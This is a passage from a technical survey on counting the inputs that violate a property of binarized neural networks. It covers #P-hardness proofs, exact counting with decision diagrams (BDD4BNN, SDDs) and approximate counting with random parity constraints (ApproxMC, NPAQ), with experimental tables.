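In a dense layer, every neuron is connected to every input. A neuron that needs 50 true literals out of 100 stays undecided until the search has fixed at least 50 inputs. Until then, it links all the remaining inputs, so the formula cannot split into independent parts. If nothing else restricts the inputs, this is true for all 2^49 (about 560 trillion) settings of the first 49. Branching on the neuron's output does not help, because it leaves a fixed condition on the same 100 inputs.

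The cache is hardly more useful, because with 50 neurons a stored part can be reused only if all 50 gaps match. Each neuron has its own pattern of +1 and −1 weights, so two settings that give one neuron the same gap usually give another neuron different gaps. If the weights are random, two of the 1,024 settings of ten inputs almost never produce the same 50 gaps. Trained weights are not random, so the cache may help more on some networks.

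A better branching order cannot remove the problem. SharpSAT-TD computes its order from a tree decomposition, which identifies small groups of variables whose removal splits the formula into separate parts. For a dense layer with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, every tree decomposition contains a group of at least 50 variables. Yang, Lai and Meel expect tree decomposition to be less effective when constraints are long or share many variables, as in multi-dimensional knapsack problems. Dense layers have the same structure. Convolutional layers are easier to split because each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image.

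### Turning any formula into a network

A better search algorithm might handle dense layers, but any algorithm is limited in what it can do for all networks. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions when each solution is easy to check. Valiant proved in 1979 that #SAT is among the hardest problems in #P. Baluta and colleagues show that counting a BNN's violations is at least as hard, which makes it #P-hard, by turning any CNF formula into a BNN. Each clause becomes a neuron that computes "or", and one last neuron computes the "and" of the clauses.

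With +1 for true and −1 for false, the five-variable formula becomes

q₁ = 1 ↔ a + b + 1 ≥ 0

q₂ = 1 ↔ −a + c + d + 2 ≥ 0

q₃ = 1 ↔ d + e + 1 ≥ 0

y = 1 ↔ q₁ + q₂ + q₃ − 3 ≥ 0

where each q is −1 if its inequality fails. For a clause with m literals, the weighted sum is −m if all of them are false and at least −m + 2 otherwise, so a bias of m − 1 separates the two cases. Baluta and colleagues print a bias of m, with which the neuron would output 1 even when every literal is false. With the corrected bias, the inputs that give y = 1 are exactly the models of the formula, 16 in each case. Counting the inputs with property "y = 1" therefore counts the models.

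Their written proof also mistakenly gives every occurrence of a literal its own input, so the example would have seven inputs instead of five. The network would then accept 3 × 7 × 3 = 63 of the 128 inputs, because copies of the same variable, such as a, could take different values. The property has to require that these copies agree, or the clauses have to share inputs, as they do above.

Variables that do not occur in a clause need some care too. Neuron q₁ has no connection to c, d or e, which amounts to a weight of 0, and a dense layer with only ±1 weights has no such weight. The proof simply leaves out the connection. To extend it to dense layers, one can give each variable a second input, marked with a prime, and let the property require the two to be equal. Neuron q₁ then becomes

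a + a′ + b + b′ + c − c′ + d − d′ + e − e′ + 2 ≥ 0

The absent variables cancel, and 2a + 2b + 2 ≥ 0 is again false only when a and b are both −1. The network now has ten inputs. Only 32 of their 1,024 settings satisfy the equalities, and 16 of those give y = 1. So counting is #P-hard even for dense networks with one hidden layer.

### What the hardness result rules out

A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of its input. If such an algorithm could count violations exactly for every BNN, it could also count the models of every Boolean formula. That would be a much stronger result than solving SAT in polynomial time. As Sharma and colleagues recount, Toda proved in 1989 that a single call to a #P oracle is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with P and NP. Hardly anyone expects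 all of these problems to have polynomial-time algorithms.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Setting every variable to true satisfies any formula without negations, yet *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* lists such formulas among those for which #SAT remains intractable. A network's violations may therefore be very hard to count even when one of them is obvious.

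Estimating the count is also hard in general. A fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme would provide an (ε, δ) guarantee for any chosen ε and δ, in time polynomial in the size of the network, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Baluta and colleagues note that no such scheme can exist for BNNs unless NP = RP. RP is the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve with no false "yes" answers, though it may give some false "no" answers.

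An estimate within the guarantee is 0 exactly when the true count is 0, so the scheme could detect whether a formula is satisfiable. One could also find a model by fixing the variables one at a time, each to a value that keeps the estimate positive, and then check the model to rule out false "yes" answers. Practical approximate counters provide (ε, δ) guarantees by calling a SAT solver, which can take exponential time.

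### The yes/no question, and some easier cases

Deciding whether a violating input exists is also hard. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a BNN output +1. The problem is in NP because a proposed input can be checked quickly by running the network on it. To prove hardness, they use nearly the same construction as Baluta and colleagues, but with the correct bias and one shared input per variable. A remark about the "and" neuron misprints its output as −1 in every case, but the formula beside it is right. The proof works as long as connections may be missing. The construction also preserves the number of solutions, so it shows that counting is #P-hard for such networks too, although Goyal and Dutta do not claim this.

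They then consider occlusion, in which a rectangle covers part of an image. If every covered pixel can take its own grey value, deciding whether some occlusion changes the label is again NP-complete. Their proof of membership in NP uses a vector of ±1 values as the evidence to check, an error that is easy to repair by using the rectangle's position and the new grey values instead.

If all covered pixels must have the same grey value c, the problem is easy. For a fixed rectangle, the sum in each first-layer neuron has the form m·c + q, so the neuron's output changes at most once as c increases. A first layer of N neurons therefore has at most N of these breakpoints, and the network's output is constant between them. Goyal and Dutta test each breakpoint and one value below the lowest. This can miss a violation when m is negative. For example, a neuron with the sum −c + 1 outputs +1 at the breakpoint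 1 and at 0.9, but −1 at every value above 1. Testing one more value in each interval between breakpoints, and one above the highest, fixes the algorithm and keeps it polynomial. Counting the grey levels in the intervals where the label differs from the original then gives an exact count for that rectangle.

Hardness results like these concern the worst case over all networks, so they don't establish how hard a particular trained network is. Some kinds of network are provably easy, such as BNNs with very few neurons in the first layer. A program can go through the input bits one by one and record how many settings of the bits so far lead to each combination of running totals in those neurons. The final totals determine the first layer's outputs and therefore the network's output. With 100 input bits and three neurons, there are at most 101³ combinations, or about a million, which is easy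 to handle even though there are 2^100 inputs. With 50 neurons the bound is 101^50, which is larger than the number of inputs.

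## Exact counting with binary decision diagrams

The exact counters described so far produce a circuit as a by-product of a search. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a more restricted circuit, which a program can build constraint by constraint without searching. Once a network's diagram is built, counting takes a single pass over it. Building the diagram is harder, because it may not fit in memory.

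### A diagram for "at least 2 of 3"

A BDD is a directed graph with a root and two leaves, the 1-leaf and the 0-leaf. Each node except the leaves tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for each value of that variable. To evaluate the function on an input, one starts at the root and follows the edges that match the input until reaching a leaf. In an *ordered* BDD (OBDD), all paths test the variables in the same order, although a path may skip some.

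The complete decision tree for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 has seven nodes: one for x₁, two for x₂ and four for x₃. Two rules reduce it to four nodes. The first removes any node whose edges both lead to the same place. This removes two of the x₃ nodes, because x₃ doesn't matter when x₁ and x₂ are equal. The second merges nodes that test the same variable and have the same successors, which turns the other two x₃ nodes into one.

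| Node | Tests | True so far | Edge for 1 | Edge for 0 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | none | B | C | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| B | x₂ | one | 1-leaf | D | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| C | x₂ | none | D | 0-leaf | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| D | x₃ | one | 1-leaf | 0-leaf | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The last column gives, for each node, the number of settings of the remaining variables that lead to the 1-leaf. It is computed from the bottom row upward. The edge from B to the 1-leaf skips x₃, which can take either value, so this edge contributes 2. The root's entry, 4, is the number of models.

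A diagram is reduced when neither rule can shrink it further. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Bryant showed that a function has only one reduced diagram for a given variable order. So if no input violates a property, the reduced diagram of the violations is just the 0-leaf.

### Why a neuron is small and a layer may not be

Nodes B and C differ only in how many inputs are true so far. Larger thresholds work the same way, so the diagram needs at most one node for each combination of position and running total. In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, the journal version of the BDD4BNN paper, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues construct a diagram for "at least k of n" with k(n − k + 1) + 2 nodes, including the leaves. That makes 6 nodes for "at least 2 of 3" and 2,552 for "at least 50 of 100". Their algorithm creates these nodes directly and doesn't need the two reduction rules.

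A region of bit flips is also a cardinality constraint, so its diagram is just as compact. The region within four flips of a 784-pixel image contains about 15.7 billion images, and its diagram has 3,902 nodes.

A diagram can grow exponentially with the number of neurons it combines, because it may need a separate node for every combination of their running totals. The diagram for "at least 50 of 100 inputs are 1" has at most 50 nodes per variable. Two such neurons with different weights may need 50² = 2,500 nodes per variable, and five may need 50⁵, or about 310 million. The same growth in combinations makes the cache of a search-based counter ineffective on dense layers.

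The variable order has no effect on the size for a single cardinality constraint, since only the number of true literals matters. For other functions it can matter enormously. Zhang and colleagues use the example

(x₁ ↔ y₁) ∧ (x₂ ↔ y₂)

With the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the reduced diagram has 8 nodes including the leaves, because the values in each pair no longer matter once the pair has been checked. With the order x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂, it has 11, because it must store both x values until it reads the y values. For 50 pairs, the first order needs 152 nodes and the second about 3.4 × 10¹⁵. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general.

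### How BDD4BNN builds the diagram

BDD4BNN treats each layer of the network as a block and first translates the neurons into cardinality constraints. A small network from the journal version has three inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

y₁ ↔ at least 1 of ¬x₁, x₂, x₃

y₂ ↔ at least 2 of ¬x₁, ¬x₂, x₃

class 1 ↔ y₁ ∧ ¬y₂

All other inputs belong to class 2. The network assigns 110 to class 1, and the task is to count the inputs within one bit flip of 110 that it assigns to class 2.

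The region within one bit flip of 110 contains the inputs 110, 010, 100 and 111. BDD4BNN represents it by the decision diagram of the condition "at least 2 of x₁, x₂, ¬x₃ are true".

For the first block, the tool builds a diagram for each neuron's constraint and links it to a new variable for the neuron's output. It then joins these diagrams with "and" and restricts the result to the region. The final diagram has one model per input: 110, 010 and 111 each appear with y₁y₂ = 10, and 100 appears with y₁y₂ = 00.

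Removing x₁, x₂ and x₃ from this diagram leaves 10 and 00, the only patterns that can reach the next block. The next block's diagram therefore doesn't need to be correct for 01 or 11. Zhang and colleagues call this step input propagation. It helps most when the region produces few of the possible patterns.

**Composition.** In a deeper network, BDD4BNN would build the second block's diagram over those patterns, join it to the first with "and", and eliminate the variables between the two blocks. Eliminating them does not change the count, because each input determines their values.

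Each class gets its own diagram, built from its comparisons with the other classes. In this example, the diagram for class 1 accepts the pattern 10, and the diagram for class 2 accepts 00. Composing these diagrams with the hidden block gives three inputs for class 1 (110, 010 and 111) and one for class 2 (100).

**The count.** The number of violations is the size of the region minus the count for the correct class, 4 − 3 = 1.

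A block with 100 neurons requires many "and" operations, and their grouping affects the speed. BDD4BNN recursively splits the neurons in half, builds a diagram for each half, and joins the two. This produces the same final diagram as adding one neuron at a time, but was about twice as fast in preliminary tests by Zhang and colleagues. Composition has the worst theoretical complexity of all the steps, since its bound grows exponentially with the number of variables in the diagrams.

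### Using several processor cores

The tool in the conference version runs on one core and uses CUDD, a standard library of BDD operations. The journal version's tool, BNNQuanalyst, can also use Sylvan, which runs these operations in parallel. Zhang and colleagues tried parallelizing the work at three levels.

Parallelizing individual operations helps on large networks and regions, but on small ones the cores spend too much time waiting for each other. Parallelizing within a block gives them more independent work, because the two halves of a hidden block are built at the same time, as are the diagrams of the ten output classes. Together, the two measures gave steadier gains across networks and regions of all sizes.

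Building all the blocks at once did not help. This rules out input propagation, because a block's possible input patterns are known only after the previous block is finished. Zhang and colleagues expected it to help at least for the full input space, where propagation saves little, but it did not help there either, because it left fewer cores for the work inside the blocks.

### How large a network it can handle

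Zhang and colleagues trained 12 BNNs on MNIST, with the images reduced to between 9 and 784 black-and-white pixels. Each run had one core, 128 GB of memory and eight hours.

They first built diagrams for the full input space of the smallest networks. This took 0.78 seconds for a network with 16 input bits and 32 hidden neurons. With 36 input bits and 25 hidden neurons, it took about three hours, and the BDD library held 153 million nodes at the end. A network with 64 input bits and only ten hidden neurons timed out.

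Much larger networks are feasible when the regions are small. The table gives the average construction time in seconds for the regions around ten test images, one per digit. Layer sizes are listed from the input to the ten classes.

| Network | Layer sizes | 2 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 64:10:10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| P6 | 100:50:10 | 0.25 | 109 | 2,293 | 17,811 (5 timeouts) |
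| P7 | 100:100:10 | 0.65 | 653 | 17,399 (1 timeout) | all out of memory |
| P8 | 100:50:20:10 | 0.14 | 45 | 1,147 | 12,491 (1 timeout) |
| P9 | 100:100:50:10 | 2.0 | 1,429 | 17,039 (3 timeouts, 1 out of memory) | all out of memory |
| P10 | 100:50:30:30:10 | 0.30 | 101 | 1,910 | 20,484 (5 timeouts) |
| P11 | 784:30:50:50:50:10 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 12 | 238 |
| P12 | 784:50:50:50:50:10 | 12 | 17 | 403 | 11,058 (1 timeout) |

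Layer width affects construction time more than the number of layers does. P7, which doubles the hidden layer of P6 from 50 to 100 neurons, takes six times as long to construct at four flips. P8 adds a 20-neuron layer to P6, and its construction is more than twice as fast, presumably because the ten class diagrams then cover 20 variables instead of 50.

The size of the region is a poor predictor of the time and memory the construction needs. For P11, six flips give about 319 trillion images and the construction takes four minutes on average, whereas for P7 they give only 1.3 billion inputs and every attempt ran out of memory. P11's first hidden layer has 30 neurons with 784 inputs each, so a few flips probably change few of the neurons' outputs, and only a small number of patterns reach the later layers.

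Flipping up to four bits of a 100-bit input gives about 4.1 million inputs, few enough to run through the network one by one. For the 100-bit networks, the diagram's main advantage at that distance is therefore that it can answer further questions. The P11 regions are far too large to enumerate in a few minutes.

### The comparison with NPAQ

NPAQ, the tool of Baluta and colleagues, estimates the count with an approximate model counter. Zhang and colleagues ran BDD4BNN and NPAQ on 120 problems, covering four networks, ten images and distances of two to four flips. BDD4BNN solved all of them and NPAQ timed out on five. On average, BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster, depending on the network and the distance.

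BDD4BNN's speed advantage over NPAQ shrinks quickly as the region grows. On P7, BDD4BNN was 416 times faster at two flips, 40 times at three and 5 times at four. NPAQ's time roughly quadrupled with each additional flip, while BDD4BNN's grew about thirtyfold. If these growth rates continued, the tools would take about the same time at five flips. On P11, however, BDD4BNN was still 1,250 times faster at four flips.

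Zhang and colleagues also used their exact counts to check NPAQ's guarantee. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of the estimates should fall within the stated factor of 1.8. Of the 115 estimates, 89 did, or 77%. This is weak evidence against NPAQ, because a true success rate of 80% would give 92 on average, and a shortfall of three is well within chance.

The tools may also have counted different things. BDD4BNN took the image's true class as correct, while NPAQ used the network's own label for the unaltered image. The true class and the network's label differed for 14 of the 40 combinations of network and image, and the conference paper does not mention adjusting NPAQ for this. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues switched to NPAQ's definition and still describe BDD4BNN as more accurate than NPAQ and, on average, hundreds of times faster.

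For P9, the conference paper reports that the average violation rate rises from 26% at three flips to 97% at four, but the 97% cannot be right. The paper also reports that for four of the ten images, at most 3% of the inputs within four flips are violations. Even if every input around the other six were a violation, the average over the nine images that NPAQ solved could not exceed 68%. Figures from an exact algorithm can still be wrong if it is run incorrectly or its results are misreported.

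### Learning the diagram by asking questions

Before BDD4BNN, Shih, Darwiche and Choi used a different method to build diagrams of BNNs in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning* (2019). Their method adapts Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown function from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the function's value on one input, which requires only running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed diagram agrees with the network on the whole region.

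A SAT solver answers the equivalence queries. Given formulas for the network and the diagram, it searches for an input on which they differ. If it finds one, the learner corrects the diagram and queries the solver again. If none exists, the diagram is exact and can be used for counting.

According to Zhang and colleagues, building a diagram that ends up with n nodes and m variables takes n equivalence queries and 6n² + n·log(m) membership queries. A final diagram with 1,000 nodes therefore requires 1,000 calls to the SAT solver and about 6 million runs of the network. One with a million nodes would require about 6 trillion runs.

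The method's advantage is that it never builds the intermediate diagrams, which can be much larger than the final one, but in practice it has been limited to very small networks. It took 403 seconds for a network with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 classes at a distance of six flips. BDD4BNN took about 3 seconds at the same distance for P5, which has twice as many hidden neurons and ten classes.

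### Neurons with real-valued weights

Some networks have binary inputs and outputs at every neuron but ordinary real-valued weights. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

This neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true, so it has the same small diagram as before. But in general, different settings of the first few inputs lead to different running totals, so few nodes can merge. The best general bound that Shi and colleagues cite is on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes for n inputs, or 2^128 for 256 inputs.

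With integer weights, many input settings lead to the same total. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The running total can take at most about 2W values, so the diagram has on the order of n·W nodes. The algorithm is *pseudo-polynomial*: its running time is polynomial in the size of the weights but exponential in their number of digits. Real weights must first be rounded. Keeping two decimals turns the example into 115·A + 95·B − 105·C ≥ 52, with W = 367. Each further decimal makes W about ten times larger.

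Shi and colleagues tested the algorithm on single neurons that use 256 inputs to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With one digit of precision the neurons were about 97.8% accurate, and with two digits 98.6%. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. A count obtained after rounding is exact for the rounded neuron, which may label some inputs differently from the original. It is exact for the deployed network only if that network uses the rounded weights.

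*Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) addresses the same problem for neurons with real weights and ±1 inputs. It builds their diagrams with boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak rules into an accurate one.

### From neurons to a network with SDDs

Shi and colleagues connect the neurons' circuits as in the network and convert the whole into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). While a BDD node branches on one variable, an SDD node can branch on a group of variables at once, using conditions of which exactly one is true. SDDs include OBDDs as a special case and still allow counting in one pass. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) shows that they are exponentially smaller for some functions. Joining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so a long series of joins can still produce an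 unmanageably large diagram.

Their case study uses 16 × 16 black-and-white images of handwritten digits from the USPS dataset. The convolutional networks distinguish two digits. A 3 × 3 filter moves over the image in steps of two pixels, a 2 × 2 filter moves over the first filter's output in steps of two, and a final neuron combines the nine resulting bits. The neurons here were compiled exactly, without rounding.

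The SDD for zeros against ones has 5,900 nodes and covers all 2^256 images, a far larger region than any in the BDD4BNN experiments. But the network is also much simpler. Each of the nine bits depends on only a 5 × 5 patch of pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap in a single row or column. The filter sizes imply that the network never reads the last three rows and columns. We can therefore infer little from this result about dense layers with 50 or 100 neurons.

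### Average robustness

Shi and colleagues define the robustness of an input as the smallest number of bit flips that changes its label. A single pass over an OBDD can find it. At each node, the edge for the input's actual value has length 0 and the other edge has length 1, so the robustness is the length of the shortest path from the root to the opposite leaf. In the diagram for "at least 2 of 3", the input 111 needs two flips to reach the 0-leaf.

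Shi and colleagues compute the average robustness over all inputs with a series of diagrams. The first contains the inputs with label 1. The second keeps only those that stay in the first after any single flip, so their robustness is at least 2. Each later diagram filters the previous one in the same way, until no inputs are left. For "at least 2 of 3", the first diagram contains four inputs, the second only 111, and the third none. The robustness values of the four inputs therefore add up to 4 + 1 = 5. By symmetry, the values for the inputs with label 0 also add up to 5, so the average over all eight inputs is 10/8 = 1.25.

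They compared two networks that tell ones from twos and differ only in the random seed for training.

| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The networks are almost equally accurate, but Net 1 is much more robust than Net 2. It is more than three times as robust over all images, but less than twice as robust over real digits. Nearly all of the 2^256 images look like noise, and measuring over all of them overstates Net 1's robustness on real digits by a factor of more than two.

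### Other questions for a finished diagram

BDD4BNN keeps a diagram for each class, so it can show which classes the violating inputs are assigned to. For P11, within two flips of the test image of a 1, every violating input was labelled 2. An analyst can also read the violating inputs from the diagrams, or add another constraint to select those with a certain property.

Zhang and colleagues search for the largest region around an image in which the violation rate stays within a chosen limit. They start with a region of three flips. If the rate is above the limit, they intersect the existing diagrams with a smaller region. If not, they build diagrams only for the inputs exactly one flip further out and add them to the existing ones. With limits of 0% and 3%, this search finished in 74 of 80 cases. For the image of a 2 on P9, it found a maximum of one flip when no violations were allowed and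 four flips when up to 3% of the inputs could be violations.

Diagrams can also be used to explain a label. A *prime-implicant explanation* is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the label whatever the other inputs are. For one image of a zero, Shi and colleagues found an explanation with only three white pixels, so the network labels at least one eighth of all possible images as zero. They then filled in the other 253 pixels to draw an image that looks like a one but still gets the label zero.

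Zhang and colleagues also compute the *essential features* that all inputs with a given label in the region share. For P12 and an image of a 1, they identified the pixels shared by all inputs within four flips that the network mistakes for a 2, and did the same for those it mistakes for a 5. Sampling could not rule out an unseen violation that lacks these pixels.

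## Approximate counting with random parity constraints

Exact counters run out of time or memory on wide, dense layers because they have to keep a separate result for too many combinations of running totals. An approximate counter avoids this by cutting the set of violations down at random until only a few dozen remain, listing those, and scaling their number up to estimate the total. The idea comes from a theoretical procedure that Stockmeyer published in 1983. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi turned it into a practical program, ApproxMC, in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), and NPAQ uses the third version of that program.

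### Halving the solutions

A parity constraint, or XOR constraint, fixes whether the number of true variables in a list is odd or even. For example, a ⊕ c ⊕ d = 1 holds when exactly one or all three of a, c and d are true. ApproxMC generates each constraint at random, tossing a coin for each input variable to decide whether it joins the list and one more coin to choose between odd and even.

Because of that last coin, any given solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2. On average, one constraint keeps half of the solutions, wherever they lie in the input space, and m constraints keep about one in 2^m. The m constraints divide the solutions into 2^m cells, one for each combination of odd and even parities, and the coin flips determine which cell is kept.

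ApproxMC works in five steps:

1. List the solutions of the formula with a SAT solver, up to a fixed limit. If there are fewer than the limit, return their exact number and stop.
2. Draw a random sequence of parity constraints on the input variables.
3. Find the smallest m for which the first m constraints leave fewer solutions than the limit.
4. Count the n solutions that are left and record n · 2^m.
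5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new constraints, and return the median of the recorded numbers.

To list solutions, the program calls the solver, adds a clause that excludes the solution it found, and calls the solver again. The first step is useful when violations are rare, because it counts them exactly if there are fewer than the limit, which is 72 at NPAQ's usual settings.

Step 3 does not have to try every m. The 2013 version drew new constraints for each m. Since its second version, in 2016, the program has used one sequence of constraints per trial, so each further constraint can only remove solutions. The program can therefore double m until few enough solutions remain, then narrow down the answer. For 100 input bits, this takes on the order of seven checks instead of up to 100.

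### Three trials by hand

The example formula from exact search, (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c ∨ d) ∧ (d ∨ e), has 16 models. Suppose a trial stops once five or fewer models are left.

| Trial | First constraint | Models left | Second constraint | Models left | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ⊕ c ⊕ d = 1 | 7 | b ⊕ e = 1 | 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 2 | d = 0 | 4 | not needed | | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| 3 | c ⊕ d ⊕ e = 0 | 9 | a ⊕ e = 0 | 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

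In the second trial, the coins put only d on the list. Just four of the 16 models have d false, so the estimate is half the true count and misses a tolerance of 1.8. The median of the three estimates is 12, which is too low by a factor of 1.33 and within the tolerance. (With the real limit of 72, ApproxMC would simply have listed all 16 models in the first step.)

### Why pairwise independence is enough

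Solutions do not satisfy random parity constraints independently of one another. For example, if three of the assignments 000, 011, 101 and 110 satisfy a parity constraint, the fourth does too.

Any two solutions, however, survive independently of each other. Two different solutions differ in at least one variable, and the coin for that variable makes their parities equally likely to match or differ. The odd-or-even coin then decides which parity survives. The probability that both solutions survive is therefore 1/4, as it would be if each had its own coin. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* calls this property 2-universality, also known as pairwise independence.

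Now let N be the number of violations and Z the number that survive m constraints. Each survives with probability 2^(−m), so the expected value is

E[Z] = N / 2^m

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all pairs. Pairwise independence makes every covariance zero, and groups of three or more never enter the formula. What remains is

Var[Z] = N · 2^(−m) · (1 − 2^(−m)) ≤ E[Z]

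Yang and Meel (2023), in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*, then apply Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and the variance. With μ for the expected value, it gives

Pr[Z ≤ β·μ] ≤ 1 / (1 + (1 − β)²·μ) for β between 0 and 1

and the same bound with (γ − 1)² for the chance that Z is at least γ·μ, where γ is greater than 1.

For example, with a million violations and 14 constraints, about 61 violations should survive, with a standard deviation of at most 7.8. The chance that the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 1.8 is at most 7.7%, and the chance that it is too high by that factor is at most 2.5%. These bounds would be much smaller if violations survived fully independently of one another, but a truly random selection of inputs has no short formula to give a SAT solver.

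These percentages hold for a fixed m. ApproxMC has to choose m from the same random counts, so a trial can stop too early or too late. Yang and Meel account for this and put the chance that a single trial misses the tolerance at no more than 36%.

### The price of a smaller ε

At NPAQ's default setting of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of runs give an answer within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The guarantee does not limit the error in the other runs. When two networks are compared, the ranges for their true counts can overlap unless the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 1.8², or 3.24.

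The tolerance determines how many solutions ApproxMC may have to list in each cell. Yang and Meel give the limit as

9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)²

which the program rounds up. Some older versions add one, according to Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*. The square is there because the relative spread of Z shrinks only with the square root of its expected value. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many solutions.

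Baluta and colleagues measured the effect on three formulas about a network that predicts income from census records and has hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons. Each formula describes the people whose predicted income rises when one attribute changes. The table gives the running time in hours for δ = 0.2, next to the limit from the formula.

| ε | Limit per cell | Marital status | Race | Gender |
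|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 119 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 228 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1,299 | 8.79 | 3.10 | 3.23 |

When ε falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the limit on solutions per cell grows 18-fold and the running times grow by factors of 26, 11 and 12. Baluta and colleagues report the average of these three factors, 16. They also write that the number of SAT calls depends only on δ, which is true only if listing a whole cell counts as one call. *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* (Pote, Meel and Yang, 2025) counts one call for every listed solution, so the number of calls in its analysis is proportional to the limit.

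The extra time made very little difference to the estimates, which differed by at most about 10% across the four settings for each of the three formulas. An analyst who needs a guarantee of 10% still has to spend the extra time, because close agreement on three formulas doesn't guarantee it on others.

### The price of a smaller δ

The median of t trials can miss the tolerance only if at least half of the trials miss it. With a chance of at most 0.36 per trial, the probability of this is at most the sum of

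C(t, k) · 0.36^k · 0.64^(t−k)

over all k from (t + 1)/2 to t, where t is odd and C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of t. ApproxMC uses the smallest odd t that brings this sum down to δ. (The published pseudocode has a simpler and more cautious rule, ⌈17 · log₂(3/δ)⌉, which would require 84 trials for δ = 0.1 instead of 21.)

The next table lists the number of trials from this sum and NPAQ's running times in hours for the same three formulas, with ε = 0.1.

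| δ | Trials | Marital status | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 8.79 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 15.74 | 5.80 | 6.02 |
| 0.05 | 33 | 22.48 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| 0.01 | 67 | over 24 | 14.68 | 15.48 |

The times grow nearly linearly with the number of trials. For race, each trial adds about 12 minutes to a fixed overhead of a little over an hour. This overhead probably comes from the first trial, which has to search for m from scratch, while later trials start near the previous value. By the same calculation, the marital status formula would have needed about 42 hours at δ = 0.01.

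Increasing confidence therefore takes less computation than increasing precision. Making δ ten times smaller adds roughly 50 trials, whereas making ε ten times smaller can make every trial 50 or more times as long.

### NPAQ's running times

Baluta and colleagues trained networks of four architectures and saved them at several stages of training, which gave 84 models with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. They produced 1,056 formulas from these models and allowed each formula one processor core, 4 GB of memory and 24 hours.

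NPAQ solved 1,025 of the formulas, or 97.1%. It had solved 93.2% after 12 hours, so doubling the time added only 3.9 percentage points.

That success rate is due in large part to small input regions. Of the 1,056 formulas, 960 concern robustness, and 600 of these cover the inputs within two bit flips of an image. Such a region has only 5,051 inputs, which a computer can run through the network almost instantly. The other 96 formulas, on trojans and fairness, have input spaces of size 2^96 and 2^66, far too large to check every input. NPAQ still solved 80 of them within 12 hours and 91 within 24.

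Of the 31 timeouts, 27 came from the deepest architecture, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. There, NPAQ timed out on none of the 30 test images with two flips, one with three flips, four with four flips and 17 with five flips. The other four timeouts came from the architecture with layers of 100 and 50 neurons. NPAQ never timed out on networks with a single layer of 100 neurons or with layers of 50 and 20. The deepest architecture is also the widest, so these results can't separate the effects of depth and width.

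The violation rate had no visible effect on the running time. This is plausible because every trial ends with a list of fewer than 72 inputs, however many violations there are, and doubling the count requires only one more parity constraint.

### Long constraints are hard for SAT solvers

Each parity constraint contains, on average, half of the variables it is drawn from. NPAQ's formulas can have millions of variables, but NPAQ counts solutions projected onto the network's inputs, so its parity constraints need only involve input variables. With 100 input bits, each constraint contains about 50 variables on average.

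A parity constraint on fifty variables is still hard for a solver to handle. The solver can infer nothing from it until it has set all but one of the variables, and writing the constraint without helper variables would take 2^49 clauses. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) adds that parity constraints are fundamentally difficult for resolution, the kind of reasoning that SAT solvers use. ApproxMC therefore relies on CryptoMiniSat, which can process formulas that mix clauses with parity constraints (*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, 2024). The third and fourth versions of ApproxMC mainly improved how it handles these formulas.

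Including each variable with a lower probability would also shorten the constraints, but similar solutions would then tend to satisfy or fail them together, which makes the estimates less reliable. This would particularly affect robustness counts, because all the violations lie close to one image. Two inputs that differ in four bits have different parities half of the time under the standard scheme, but only 17% of the time if each variable is included with a probability of 5%.

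In *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020), Meel and Akshay replace 2-universality with a weaker condition, *concentrated hashing*, that still controls the spread of the cell sizes. To their knowledge, this was the first work to speed up approximate counting with shorter constraints while keeping strong guarantees.

### Fewer trials through rounding

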